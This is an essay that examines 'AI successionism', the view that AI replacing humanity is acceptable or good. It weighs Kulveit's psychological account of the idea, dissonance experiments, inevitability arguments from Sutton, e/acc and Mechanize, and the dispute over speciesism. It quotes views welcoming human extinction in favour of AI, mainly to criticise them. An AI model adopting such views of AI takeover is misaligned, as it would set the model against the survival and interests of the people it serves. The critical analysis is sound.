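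A second explanation is that modern institutions trust procedures more than people. After a bad decision they add a rule or a committee, such as the ethics boards that review medical studies. When things go wrong, an official usually escapes blame only if he followed the procedure. An AI that weighs all the evidence can look like the ideal procedure. This could well explain the appeal of letting AIs decide, though it has little to do with wanting a world without humans. The same institutions are also slow to approve anything new, and would presumably want to review the AI first.

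Another possible motive is reverence for mathematics. A gifted child discovers that mathematics is more orderly than the rest of life, and that people who submit to its discipline gain power over the physical world. As an adult, he may assume that moral questions also have perfect answers that don't depend on human feeling. The critics reply, following the philosopher David Hume, that we cannot work out how the world ought to be solely from facts about how it is. They add that the joy of understanding a proof is evidence that a mind enjoying mathematics has value, but not that mathematics would have value in a universe where nobody enjoyed anything.

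The same critics admire the habit of looking past differences that once seemed important, and they see successionism as a distortion of it. The campaigns for racial equality, women's rights and animal welfare all asked people to do this, and whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon can look like the next such difference. The critics think the habit goes wrong when it leads someone to dismiss ordinary human experience, which is how we learned that anything matters.

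The evidence consists of impressions, with no comparison between San Francisco and other places where people work on AI. Hans Moravec was cheerfully predicting humanity's end in 1989, long before the present boom, and Richard Sutton works in Alberta. Plenty of people love mathematics or campaign for animals, and hardly any of them want AI to replace us. Traits this common can't explain such a rare belief on their own. The critics concede that an idea's history doesn't discredit it.

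### Whether an origin can count against a belief

Even if Kulveit is right that the engineer believes in succession because it comforts her, her belief might still be true. Similarly, if a woman believes in heaven because she is afraid of dying, her fear doesn't show that there is no heaven. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for the mistake of treating a belief's origin as a refutation.

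Origins do matter when we have to take someone's word for something. Suppose we give a claim a 10 per cent chance of being true. Suppose also that it suits AI developers so well that 60 per cent of them would endorse it if it were true, and 50 per cent would endorse it even if it were false. We pick a developer at random and she endorses it. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the claim is true becomes

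(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.51 ≈ 11.8 per cent.

If only 5 per cent of developers would endorse the claim when it was false, the same endorsement would raise the probability of the claim to about 57 per cent. Bias has therefore removed nearly all the value of her opinion as evidence, but it has not given us a reason to think the claim false. Even if 60 per cent of developers would endorse it regardless of the facts, the probability would stay at the 10 per cent we started with.

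Asking more developers helps only if their opinions are independent. Ten independent endorsements would raise the probability to about 41 per cent, but endorsements from ten colleagues who share an employer and the same worries may tell us little more than one would.

We can check an argument ourselves without taking anyone's word for it. The gaps in Derek Shiller's case for replacement would be the same whether or not he had ever worried about AI. Motives matter more when an engineer assures us that future AIs will be conscious and we have little to go on except her judgement. They can also affect which arguments we hear. If many clever people are looking for reasons to think their work is good, we should expect some of them to find impressive ones.

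One of Kulveit's critics appealed to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. People may have reached successionism by reasoning carefully about value and consciousness, which could be a reliable process. If we assume in advance that they were only relieving tension, we could make the same assumption about nearly any belief, including our own.

### The same story about the other side

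Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, commented on Kulveit's essay that somebody could write a very similar one about AI safety. He saw the essay as a more sophisticated attack in a long dispute in which each side had already spent years attributing the other's views to psychological causes. He also thought it bad form to explain why opponents hold a view before answering their arguments for it. He would have preferred a neutral account of how sets of ideas spread, then a rebuttal of successionism, and only then an explanation of its popularity.

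Other readers showed that the same charge can easily be made against people who expect AI catastrophe. One cited the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy believing in AI catastrophe because it makes them feel they have a secret and important insight. Another wondered whether being almost certain of doom might be the comfortable option, because further bad news would hardly hurt and nobody would have to worry that their own failure had made the difference.

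This doesn't prove that both sides are equally biased. An engineer with valuable shares in an AI company probably has more to gain from a convenient belief than a safety researcher does, but that claim needs evidence, which Kulveit's list of tensions doesn't provide. One of his tests for a suspicious idea is whether it makes you the hero, and that test also applies to people who believe they are defending humanity against extinction.

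Kulveit replied that he has some of the same concerns about the ideas surrounding AI doom and has notes for an essay on them. He chose successionism partly because others had already written well about the doom side. He accepted that several examples would have been better than one, but said readers miss the point of an abstract account without a case to apply it to. He also said that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken almost any ideology. If so, a reader who finds successionism less attractive after reading his essay has learned very little about whether it is true, because such an explanation would also make a true belief less attractive.

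### Kulveit's main answer

Kulveit's longest reply was to the critic who thought most successionists had reasoned their way to their view. He thinks successionism spreads by relieving tension, though he doesn't claim that most ideas do. He thinks it needs this kind of explanation because it doesn't help anyone predict events, make things or cooperate. He also thinks its ingredients aren't popular enough to explain its spread on their own. Misanthropy puts people off, for example, and concern for AIs as moral patients is not yet a powerful movement.

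Kulveit doesn't believe that successionism is spreading because its arguments are good. He argues that ethics and long-range forecasting are so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any conclusion. Without some philosophical discipline, they will tend to adopt moral theories that fit what they already wanted to believe. He adds that almost no philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he describes, and that those who examine the reasons for it find clear mistakes.

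The first part of this seems true, but it applies to everyone who is confident about the far future, including those confident that humans should always run it. The claim about philosophers is an impression, and Shiller's article shows that the number is not quite zero if replacement through falling birth rates counts.

The reply also changes Kulveit's argument. He set out to explain why successionism spreads whether or not it is true, but his explanation now depends on the arguments for successionism being poor, since good arguments could account for the spread without dissonance. The dispute therefore returns to the merits of those arguments, which is roughly where Ngo wanted to begin.

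### People who never felt the distress

One reader who agreed with most of the essay thought Kulveit was imagining his own feelings in other people. It seemed to this reader that most successionists have never felt the fear or sadness they are supposedly escaping, and that they assume progress turns out well and never seriously consider the downsides. Another reader, who favours a union of humans and AIs, pointed out that he doesn't work in AI and so has no builder's dilemma to resolve. He came to his view through the insurance argument, that a powerful AI might at least outlast whatever kills us.

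Kulveit's other tensions could still apply to both kinds of people, since anyone can dread a catastrophe or have faith in progress. But he could also say of any calm successionist that the ideology has already relieved their distress. Both distress and its absence would then count as evidence for his account. Another critic complained that talk of memetics lends scientific authority to a very old accusation, that our opponents believe what suits them, without anyone testing it.

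That criticism is a little unfair, because Kulveit's claim that the pressure is stronger on people closer to AI development could be shown to be false, and psychologists have spent decades testing the mechanism he borrows.

### What experiments on dissonance have found

In the usual test, called induced compliance, experimenters ask people to write an argument for something they oppose and then measure whether their opinions have changed. According to the standard theory, people who feel free to refuse cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they feel more dissonance and change their minds more than people who feel they have to comply. In a well-known 1983 version with only ten students in each group, the difference was very large, at 2.4 standard deviations.

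In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran an improved version of that experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 people and analysed data from 3,822 after exclusions. Most laboratories asked students to write arguments for higher tuition fees, supposedly for a university committee. Experimenters reminded one group that they could refuse and told another group to begin. A third group could also refuse, but wrote about other topics for the university to consider. Nearly all the laboratories had asked for the students' opinions at least a week earlier.

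| | Argued for the policy, free to refuse | Argued for the policy, told to begin | Wrote about other topics, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Average rise in support since the earlier survey | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| How conflicted they felt while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Students in the first group felt freer to refuse, but this made no difference to their opinions. Arguing for the policy had a small effect on opinions, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

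Part of this fits Kulveit's account. People who argued against their own views felt more conflicted and shifted their views towards what they had written. However, Vaidis and colleagues found no sign that the discomfort caused the shift. Among students who had freely argued for the policy, those who felt worse ended up supporting it less. This may simply be because the students who most disliked the policy felt worst and were hardest to persuade. The experiment was not designed to settle the question.

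The researchers also mention the possibility that students persuaded themselves by thinking up reasons. This explanation would fit the AI industry well. A founder who spends years telling investors and recruits why AI will be wonderful might come to believe it without feeling distress. The explanation would therefore also cover successionists who were never distressed.

Early dissonance experiments raise a different problem for Kulveit. They varied how much people were paid to argue against their own views, on the theory that a large payment gives people enough reason to do it and leaves little dissonance to resolve. Many AI developers are highly paid, so on the classic theory they should need a flattering story less than a badly paid volunteer would. Their salaries could still bias them through self-interest, but that is a simpler charge than Kulveit's.

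Some defenders of dissonance theory have disputed the replication, arguing that students in the group without a choice still felt moderately free and so may also have felt dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that nine earlier studies had reported even more freedom in the equivalent group and had still counted as support for the theory. Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the data in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* and found that, among students who argued for the policy, those who felt freer changed their minds more. The theory predicts this, but it may instead be that students with firm opinions felt less free and also changed their minds less.

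Sleegers and colleagues agree that they have not disproved the theory, since they tested only one way of studying it. Their survey of 104 earlier studies of this type is more worrying, because the average group had fewer than 17 people and no researchers had registered their plans in advance. A study would need about 86 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology. Sleegers and colleagues also warn that the theory may become impossible to refute, because people can reduce dissonance in so many ways, such as deciding that the matter is trivial. Kulveit's engineer presents the same difficulty, since she can choose among comforting stories.

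None of these experiments tested whether people who relieve their own tension go on to convert others, but Kulveit's account of how the idea spreads depends on it. The famous evidence for this is *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Leon Festinger, who founded dissonance theory, and two colleagues. They infiltrated a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. They reported that when neither came, the believers kept their faith and began eagerly seeking converts.

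Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, argues from newly unsealed archives that this is largely false. The group had been seeking converts well before the date. Afterwards Martin recanted and her followers soon dispersed. One of the researchers had posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had brought about the climactic events. Kelly also points to studies of failed prophecies among Pentecostals, Baha'is and Jehovah's Witnesses, in which disappointment generally made believers less active. The best-known example of dissonance turning people into missionaries therefore now looks unreliable, although Kulveit doesn't rely on it, and no event has yet disproved successionist hopes as the absence of a flood disproved Martin's.

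### What evidence would test the charge

Researchers could ask AI engineers, before their first job in the industry, how dangerous they think AI is and whether they would accept it replacing humanity. They could ask again two years later and compare the answers with those of similar people who turned down offers from AI companies. A single survey could not show whether the work changed people's views. If it found more successionists inside the industry than outside, the reason might be that people who already want AI to succeed humanity choose to work on it.

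If Kulveit is right, engineers who took the job while believing that AI was dangerous should shift most towards successionism, because their work conflicts most with their beliefs. If unthinking faith in progress is the cause, successionism should be most common among those who never worried. If people talk themselves into it, the shift should be largest among those who regularly make the company's case in public, however worried they were at the start. If the engineers' views shift no more than the other group's, working on AI is probably not what makes people successionists.

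A shift in engineers' views would not quite settle the matter, since they might learn something on the job that gives them good reason to change their minds. To help settle it, researchers could give AI developers two arguments of the same form. One would conclude that humanity should make way for beings who would get more out of the planet's resources, and the other that developers should give their salaries to people who would get more out of the money. A developer who accepts the first argument but objects to a flaw in the second that both share is probably reasoning from what suits her. Safety researchers could take a matching test, with arguments that flatter or threaten their own work.

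## The charge that inevitability is passed off as a moral reason

Some of the people whom critics call successionists predict that AI will take over from humanity whatever anyone does, and then urge us to embrace it. Critics suspect that the prediction is doing the work of a moral argument. Stripped down, the reasoning would be:

1. AI will replace humanity.
2. So we should accept this, or even welcome it.

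The conclusion doesn't follow. Everyone alive in 1850 was going to die, and that gave nobody a reason to be pleased about it. Adding the premise that whatever is bound to happen is good would make the argument valid, but the same deaths show that this premise is false.

A more believable premise is that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If nothing could prevent replacement, nobody would do wrong by failing to prevent it. That supports acceptance only in the way a dying patient accepts her illness, when she stops looking for cures and puts her affairs in order without coming to think the illness is good. Critch defined successionism as "acceptance" of replacement, and the word can mean either giving up on preventing it or approving of it.

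Someone could also argue that life has mostly improved over history, so wherever history is heading is probably better still. This argument at least appeals to evidence. But those improvements were for people, and they happened while economies and governments needed people, so they provide little evidence about a future without people.

The claim that replacement will happen is different from the claims that resisting it is useless and that it is good. A prediction that a burning house will be a ruin by morning can be correct because nobody calls the fire brigade, even though the brigade could have saved it. And if the brigade couldn't have saved the house, losing it is still bad for the owner.

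### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton gave Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable. First, no government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people don't agree on how the world should be run. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

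The lack of a united humanity is what is supposed to make resistance useless, since nobody could stop everybody. But people who disagree about how to run the world can still agree to forbid one particular thing. The last step is also less certain than it sounds, because the cleverest humans don't run the world now. Sutton himself remarked that most people have no say over who controls nuclear weapons. (A much larger gap in intelligence might matter more than the differences between people do.)

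Even if every step is right, the argument concludes that power will pass to AI or to AI-enhanced humans. Those humans might be our great-grandchildren, so it doesn't establish that humanity will be replaced. Sutton also told Patel that the outcome could be good or bad, and that any change should be voluntary.

Patel accepted all four steps and agreed with Sutton's prediction, but he didn't feel reassured or share Sutton's enthusiasm. He compared the situation to Russia under the tsar, when someone could have agreed that the country needed change and still wanted to know what kind before supporting a revolution. He said that we can't plan our children's lives but do try to give them good values, and he thought we should try to do the same for AI.

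Sutton comes closest to treating inevitability as a moral reason in his 2026 lecture abstract, where he suggests viewing AI as the inevitable next step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". Taken literally, this means that AI should be embraced because it is inevitable. More charitably, he may be using "development" to mean progress, but then his approval rests on calling the change progress, not on its being inevitable.

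NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that Sutton made a similar pair of claims at the National University of Singapore, where he called AI the universe's inevitable next step and said he expected superintelligent agents to be an "unalloyed good". He sounded much more confident there than he did with Patel. Sutton has separate reasons for thinking succession good, and they don't depend on its being inevitable.

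### Following the "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism relies more heavily on inevitability. Its manifesto, as quoted by Michelle Santiago Cortés for Studio Dirt, says the engine of technology and capitalism "cannot be stopped". Guillaume Verdon bases this on his argument that the universe favours whatever captures free energy and turns it into entropy. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which he co-wrote, says the universe does so "exponentially" and urges people to follow the "will of the universe".

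The physics doesn't support such a broad claim. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a detailed critique, examines the equation by Jeremy England on which the notes rely. In that equation, four factors determine which of two possible end states is more likely: how much energy the system dissipates on the way to each state, how close each state is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the process could run backwards, and how much the dissipation varies between possible routes. So a state reached by dissipating more energy is more likely only if the other three factors are equal.

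Everything else is rarely equal. The Earth takes in sunlight and gives off heat, and would do so even if nothing lived here. Mercury is smaller but closer to the Sun, so it absorbs and dissipates roughly as much solar energy as the Earth does, yet it has no life. To find out whether life will appear on a planet, we would have to study its chemistry in detail, just as we would without the equation.

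England's result also applies only to systems that receive energy from outside, as the Earth does from the Sun. As far as anyone knows, the universe as a whole has no outside source, so we can't use the equation to predict where the universe is heading. And if the aim were to produce entropy, civilisation would be a poor way to do it. Bacteria produce entropy as they feed and multiply, but throwing their food into a black hole would produce far more.

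Even if the physics were right, nobody would need to help machine intelligence spread if a law of nature guaranteed it. The critique compares this to falling out of an aeroplane, when you can't choose whether to obey gravity. If the law described only a tendency that people could speed up or hold back, we would still need a reason to speed it up. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil. Even if he described the nitrogen cycle perfectly, he would have given no reason to let her die.

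Verdon's notes do offer the practical reason that societies that adapt will outcompete those that try to stand still. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* summarizes the movement's choice as "accelerate or die". Staying competitive can be a sensible reason for a country to adopt a useful technology, but it is a bad reason to accept replacement, because if machines end up displacing humans, the countries that accelerated will lose their people too.

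Most of Verdon's followers don't seem to want humanity to die out. In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, titled after Verdon's pseudonym, Mowshowitz (2023) judged that Verdon would be fine with an outcome in which all humans died, but cited surveys in which perhaps 15 per cent of people using the e/acc label held that view themselves. One of Mowshowitz's readers disputed his judgement of Verdon, saying that Verdon expects markets to keep humans alive because a world with less consciousness would be worth less.

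### Mechanize's stream

The start-up Mechanize made the most detailed case that people can't choose which technologies to develop. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than to a ship's captain choosing a course. Barriers may delay the water, but it will reach the valley floor.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that technologies appear soon after they become possible, whoever is working on them. Their evidence is that different people keep inventing the same things. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico, he found irrigation, street grids, tax officials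 and a standing army in a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor matters much. If Bell had given up, Gray would have had a telephone. It is weaker evidence that an attempt to stop everyone from building a technology would fail, because nobody was trying to stop Bell and Gray. A list of simultaneous inventions also can't include technologies that nobody went on to build.

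*The future of AI is already written* is about machines taking over all human jobs, and most of its argument doesn't apply to machines replacing humanity. Companies automate because it makes them richer, and their rivals must follow, but no company or government gets richer by ceasing to exist. Competition could still lead to replacement through the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but that needs a separate argument.

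Kulveit nevertheless cites, as an example of a narrative of inevitability, Mechanize's claim that "the only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to begin it. On its own, this sounds like an attempt to skip the moral question, but Barnett and colleagues argue separately that full automation is desirable because it could bring cures, longer lives and enormous wealth. Those benefits may be less likely than they suppose, but they are moral reasons for automation, and they would count just as much if automation were optional.

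They dismiss barriers because these "will only delay the inevitable", but this is in tension with their wish to accelerate automation so that its benefits arrive sooner. If getting those benefits ten years earlier is worth working for, then a ten-year delay also matters, and people who expect the result to be terrible have reason to want one.

### What happened when people tried to restrain a technology

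Barnett and colleagues discuss six attempts at restraint:

| Technology | What people did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Printing, 15th and 16th centuries | Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers | Protestantism grew anyway |
| Industrial machinery, early 19th century | Britain banned its export | Smugglers took the designs abroad |
| Strong encryption, 1990s | The US classified it as a munition and promoted government backdoors | The policy collapsed within five years |
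| Nuclear weapons | Governments tried to limit their spread | Many countries built and stockpiled them |
| Nuclear power | The US regulated it heavily | It nearly came to an end there |
| Human cloning | Countries stopped it worldwide | Nobody has developed it in about a generation |

They argue that restraint succeeded in these two cases because nobody gave up much. Countries without nuclear power could burn coal or gas. Cloning would take decades, or even centuries, to give a country much of an advantage, so a single generation's restraint is weak evidence. They expect restraint to fail when a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military gains, as AI does.

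This is a reasonable rule, and it should worry anyone who hopes for a ban, but some technologies have been easier to restrain than others. One smuggler could carry the design of a loom, and encryption software could spread across the internet. Restraint partly worked for nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and large plants. Nine countries have them, far fewer than could build them, and South Africa dismantled the ones it had. AI resembles both kinds of technology. Training a leading model takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide, but anyone who obtains the finished model can copy it.

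The rule also counts anything short of complete prevention as failure. Barnett and colleagues grant that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, which might be enough for someone worried about humanity's survival. Choosing which version of a technology to build might also be enough. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* points out that household refrigerators could have burned natural gas, and that they run on electric motors because the electricity industry influenced what people bought. Some kind of household refrigerator may have been inevitable, and which kind hardly mattered. But the choice between versions of AI could determine whether the result is a tool or a successor.

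### Inevitability as a political story

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit says that claims to understand the arc of history should make us suspicious at once, because "every genocidal ideology has made the same claim". Singularity Weblog's *NOT Logic, BIOLogic* gives Marxism as an example, saying that belief in inevitability "turned a theory into a license". In its account, Marx was certain the revolution was coming, but it didn't arrive on schedule, and where leaders declared that it had, they enforced it at gunpoint.

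That is a good reason to watch what believers do, but a poor test of whether they are right. Kulveit himself thinks most large ideologies make such claims, and many of those never led to killing. Campaigners against slavery and for women's votes often said that history was on their side. The danger comes when people who are sure of the outcome feel entitled to remove whoever is in the way. Sutton insists that the change be voluntary, which counts against reading him that way.

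James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, is more interested in who benefits. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), he writes that when technology leaders say we can't stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us". He describes a "manufacture of inevitability" in which investors fund advanced AI because it seems near, researchers join the laboratories because the future seems to be there, and governments put off regulation to avoid holding back their own companies. Other kinds of AI are then left short of money and talent, and the prediction comes true because people acted on it.

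O'Sullivan's criticism extends beyond successionists to people who warn that AI could kill everyone, which is a little odd, since many of them are campaigning to stop it. He also doubts that superintelligence is as near as its builders say, but his political point would hold even if it arrived, because somebody would still have chosen to fund it.

His account explains how a choice can come to seem inevitable, but the choice may still be hard to reverse. Even if a thousand investors each saw that they could end the race together, none of them might be able to end it alone. Many of O'Sullivan's remedies are local, such as letting citizens' assemblies decide whether a city may use facial recognition. Only one addresses the race directly, an international agreement to limit the most dangerous research, and Sutton's first step gives a reason to doubt that countries will make one.

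The laboratory employee who expects permanent rule by an AI told Teslo, "It's not my preferred outcome." But he believed nobody could now stop superintelligence, and he saw no alternative to AI rule once it arrived. Teslo thought he sounded resigned, as if he were mentioning a fact about the tides.

He therefore believes that the outcome is coming and that resistance is useless, but he doesn't believe that the outcome is good, so it would be unfair to accuse him of turning a prediction into approval. But superintelligence, unlike a tide, depends on people like him going to work. If most of his colleagues believe that nobody can stop it, they will keep building it, which will help make their belief true.

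### Preparing for an outcome without endorsing it

The best reply to the whole charge is that sensible people plan for what they expect, even when they don't want it to happen. A town that expects floods may move its hospital to higher ground, for example. If some form of succession is very likely, people who think about which successors would be conscious, or how to keep the humans already alive safe and comfortable, may do more good than people who spend the same years failing to stop it.

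A simple calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that AI will replace humanity whatever anyone does. In the remaining 10 per cent of cases it will happen unless people prevent it, and a serious effort has a one in ten chance of succeeding. The effort then averts

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or a 1 per cent chance of the loss.

If replacement would kill all eight billion people, lowering its probability by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. Divided among a million campaigners, that is still 80 lives each. So even if replacement is almost certain, trying to prevent it can be well worthwhile.

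The same arithmetic can favour trying to shape the replacement rather than prevent it. Suppose the effort to shape it had a 2 per cent chance of turning a lethal replacement into one that let everybody now alive live out their lives. In the 90 per cent of cases that nobody can prevent, this would save 0.9 × 0.02 × 8 billion, or 144 million lives on average. Shaping beats prevention in this example whenever its chance of success is above about 1.1 per cent. Nobody knows the real probabilities, which determine which is the better use of effort.

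The calculation also leaves out the value of delay. If people have forty years left on average, a 1 per cent chance of saving everyone is worth 3.2 billion years of life. Delaying a lethal replacement by one year, in the 90 per cent of cases where it happens regardless, is worth 7.2 billion. An effort that only delayed replacement by a year could therefore be worth more than twice as much as the chance of preventing it.

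Other omissions would change the result in different directions. Restricting AI might delay useful medicines, and the money might have done more good elsewhere. Counting future generations would make the loss far larger, while someone who agreed with Derek Shiller would subtract the value of the successors' good lives. The 90 per cent isn't fixed, because it depends partly on how many people give up when they hear it.

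If replacement really were impossible to prevent, delay or improve, trying to do so would save nobody, but the laboratory employee would still have to decide whether to help bring it about. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist who is offered a job developing weapons he abhors and knows that a keener man will take it if he refuses. Some people think he should accept and work slowly. Williams thought it mattered that the chemist himself would be doing the work, and he didn't think that what someone else would do in his place could settle the question.

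## Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

People who try to prevent humanity's replacement assume that losing humanity would be bad. Some who welcome a successor dismiss this as a bias towards one's own kind. The best-known example of this accusation comes from a 2015 quarrel between Elon Musk and Larry Page, then chief executive of Google.

### What Page said to Musk

The best account is *Ego, fear and money*, a *New York Times* article by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023). They interviewed more than 80 people about the AI industry, including two who attended Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015. After dinner on the first night, Page and Musk argued beside a fire pit while other guests listened. Page said that humans would eventually merge with AI, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said the machines would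 destroy humanity. Page finally called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future.

Other versions give different dates. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, which takes its title from Musk's reply, reports that Walter Isaacson's biography puts the quarrel at Musk's 2013 birthday party. The extract on Slashdot gives 2017, the year its source, Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, came out. In Tegmark's version, Page argued that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that it would be wrong to restrain it.

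Musk has told the story several times, most recently in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He said OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. He also testified that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page said this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives", according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. Musk lost the case, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but it concerned OpenAI's shift to a for-profit structure, so the verdict doesn't show whether he quoted Page accurately.

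The only source for the remark about extinction is therefore one party to the quarrel, who was recalling it nearly eleven years later. In the *Times* account, Page expected people to merge with the machines. That would make him a transhumanist, though people would still have reason to worry if "the best would win."

### What the accusation requires

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" around 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in his 1975 book *Animal Liberation*. Singer uses it to mean a prejudice in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of others. He thinks equal interests deserve equal weight, so the same pain matters equally in a pig and a person. But he doesn't think all lives are equally valuable. In the 2023 Conversations with Tyler interview *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas*, he told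 the economist Tyler Cowen that a rich human life may well contain more happiness than a cow's.

Someone who wants humans to continue can fairly be accused of speciesism only if the AI has interests, which on Singer's view means that it must be conscious. He told Cowen that the language models of 2023 were not conscious, but in a video for Big Think he says he sees no reason in principle why a mind made of silicon chips couldn't be. The accusation also requires that the person give the AI's interests less weight than equal human interests, and do so because of species. Someone who prefers humans because she doubts that the AI feels anything is not a speciesist, even if her doubts turn out to be wrong.

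A person can also believe that torturing a conscious AI would be exactly as bad as torturing a human, and still object to AIs taking humanity's place. Billions of people want to go on living, and many want grandchildren. If AIs and humans count equally, those wishes still count in full, and an AI that nobody has built yet has no wishes to weigh against them. An argument from equal weight to replacement needs a further premise, such as Derek Shiller's, that a future with better lives is better whoever lives them. Page's insult would fit someone who planned to enslave conscious machines much better than someone who fears that such machines will kill us.

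Some people accept the label "speciesist" anyway. Spiked's *Like Elon Musk, I’m a speciesist and proud of it* (2023) thanked Musk for standing up for humankind. The philosopher Shelly Kagan questions whether speciesism is a prejudice at all. In a passage that BioEdge (2025) quotes, he asks how Singer gets from "pain is pain" to the conclusion that caring more about human pain is mere prejudice. Singer himself draws a line between beings that can feel and things that can't, and Kagan thinks that line would be hard to defend except by intuition.

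*Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* defends Kagan's conclusion with a different argument, because many philosophers found his deeply unsatisfactory. An obvious objection to his argument is that racists have had strong intuitions too. Kagan's own view is also awkward for anyone who wants to favour humans over AIs, because it gives extra importance to whatever has the potential to be a person, and a sufficiently advanced AI might qualify.

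### Panickssery on kin

Nina Panickssery admits that she is partial to humans and sees nothing wrong with it. In *why i am not a successionist*, she writes that she would not kill or sterilise her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She thinks successionists ask her to treat her species in a way nobody should treat a family. If extinction were nearly certain, she would understand wanting to leave a worthy AI behind, but she objects to choosing extinction to make way for a better AI.

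Killing or sterilising people is wrong even when they are strangers, so her example would be horrifying even without any love of family. A gentler case isolates partiality towards family. Suppose a couple could either have a child of their own or arrange for a cleverer and happier child to be born to somebody else. Most couples would choose their own child, and nobody would call them bigots. The case supports the view that people may favour their family within limits, since the couple still may not take another child's food. Panickssery asks for little more than this. She says it would be odd to tell other people to prefer her family to theirs, but she expects most of them to share her wish for humanity to survive.

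One reader replied that biology had also given him an urge to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to overcome. Another reader pointed out that such urges wreck other things we want, whereas love of family generally doesn't. The first reader still thought a preference for humans could conflict with his wish for a world with a lot of joy and many kinds of mind. But before accepting any successor, he would want to meet it and find that it delighted him as much as watching a child learn.

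Panickssery accepts very slow change to human beings, provided that each generation comes from the last and endorses the next step. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas may be an improvement, but they didn't descend from the chimpanzees.

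She also considers uploading her family to a computer that simulates their evolution at enormous speed. She thinks this might be fine if the simulation had no bugs and every generation really lived, because she values her children for themselves and not as a means of producing grandchildren. So she seems to care less about speed and biological material than about an unbroken line of descent. People who regard AIs as humanity's children would say AIs belong to that line too, but an AI trained on human writing has a much looser connection to us than a child does.

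### Williams on the cosmic point of view

At the New York symposium, according to Vox, Daniel Faggella said that people could tie their moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". The philosopher Bernard Williams thought there were no such questions. In *The Human Prejudice*, a posthumous essay published in 2006, he argues that nothing is important or unimportant to the universe, because the universe has no point of view. Most people can see that this rules out humanity being the crown of creation, but Williams adds that it also rules out humanity being cosmically insignificant, since both ideas assume a scale that doesn't exist. Humans matter to us, and we can act on that without claiming that they matter more in themselves.

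Critics reply that a racist could defend himself in the same way. Williams answers that racists have seldom treated race as a complete reason. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about other people's intelligence or morals. "It's a human being" needs no such support. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help before we know anything else about them. Williams concedes that the preference could still be a prejudice despite this difference.

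But Williams thinks the alternatives are no better justified. Singer would have us judge each individual by qualities such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why those qualities should count. If they count because we value them, then being human counts too, because we also value that. If they count because they make the world better regardless of who is judging, the argument again assumes a cosmic scale of value.

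This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the universe wants more intelligence, but a weaker one to someone who simply cares about every conscious being. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of notes on the essay, argues that a human who denies that humans are more important is also judging from a human point of view.

Sigal Samuel's version of the argument in Vox has the same limit. She writes that value is "always value to someone", and that we are valuable to ourselves. If AIs become conscious, their lives may be valuable to them too, and we can't use her principle to resolve conflicts between their interests and ours.

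Another critic, the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, thinks species is as arbitrary as race, because it is only a matter of chromosomes or of who can breed with whom. He imagines us discovering that half the population is made of silicon. He thinks we probably wouldn't mind much, and concludes that species isn't what we care about. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams by replying that we would still think of our silicon neighbours as human, because the everyday idea of a human being is older than genetics and doesn't depend on it.

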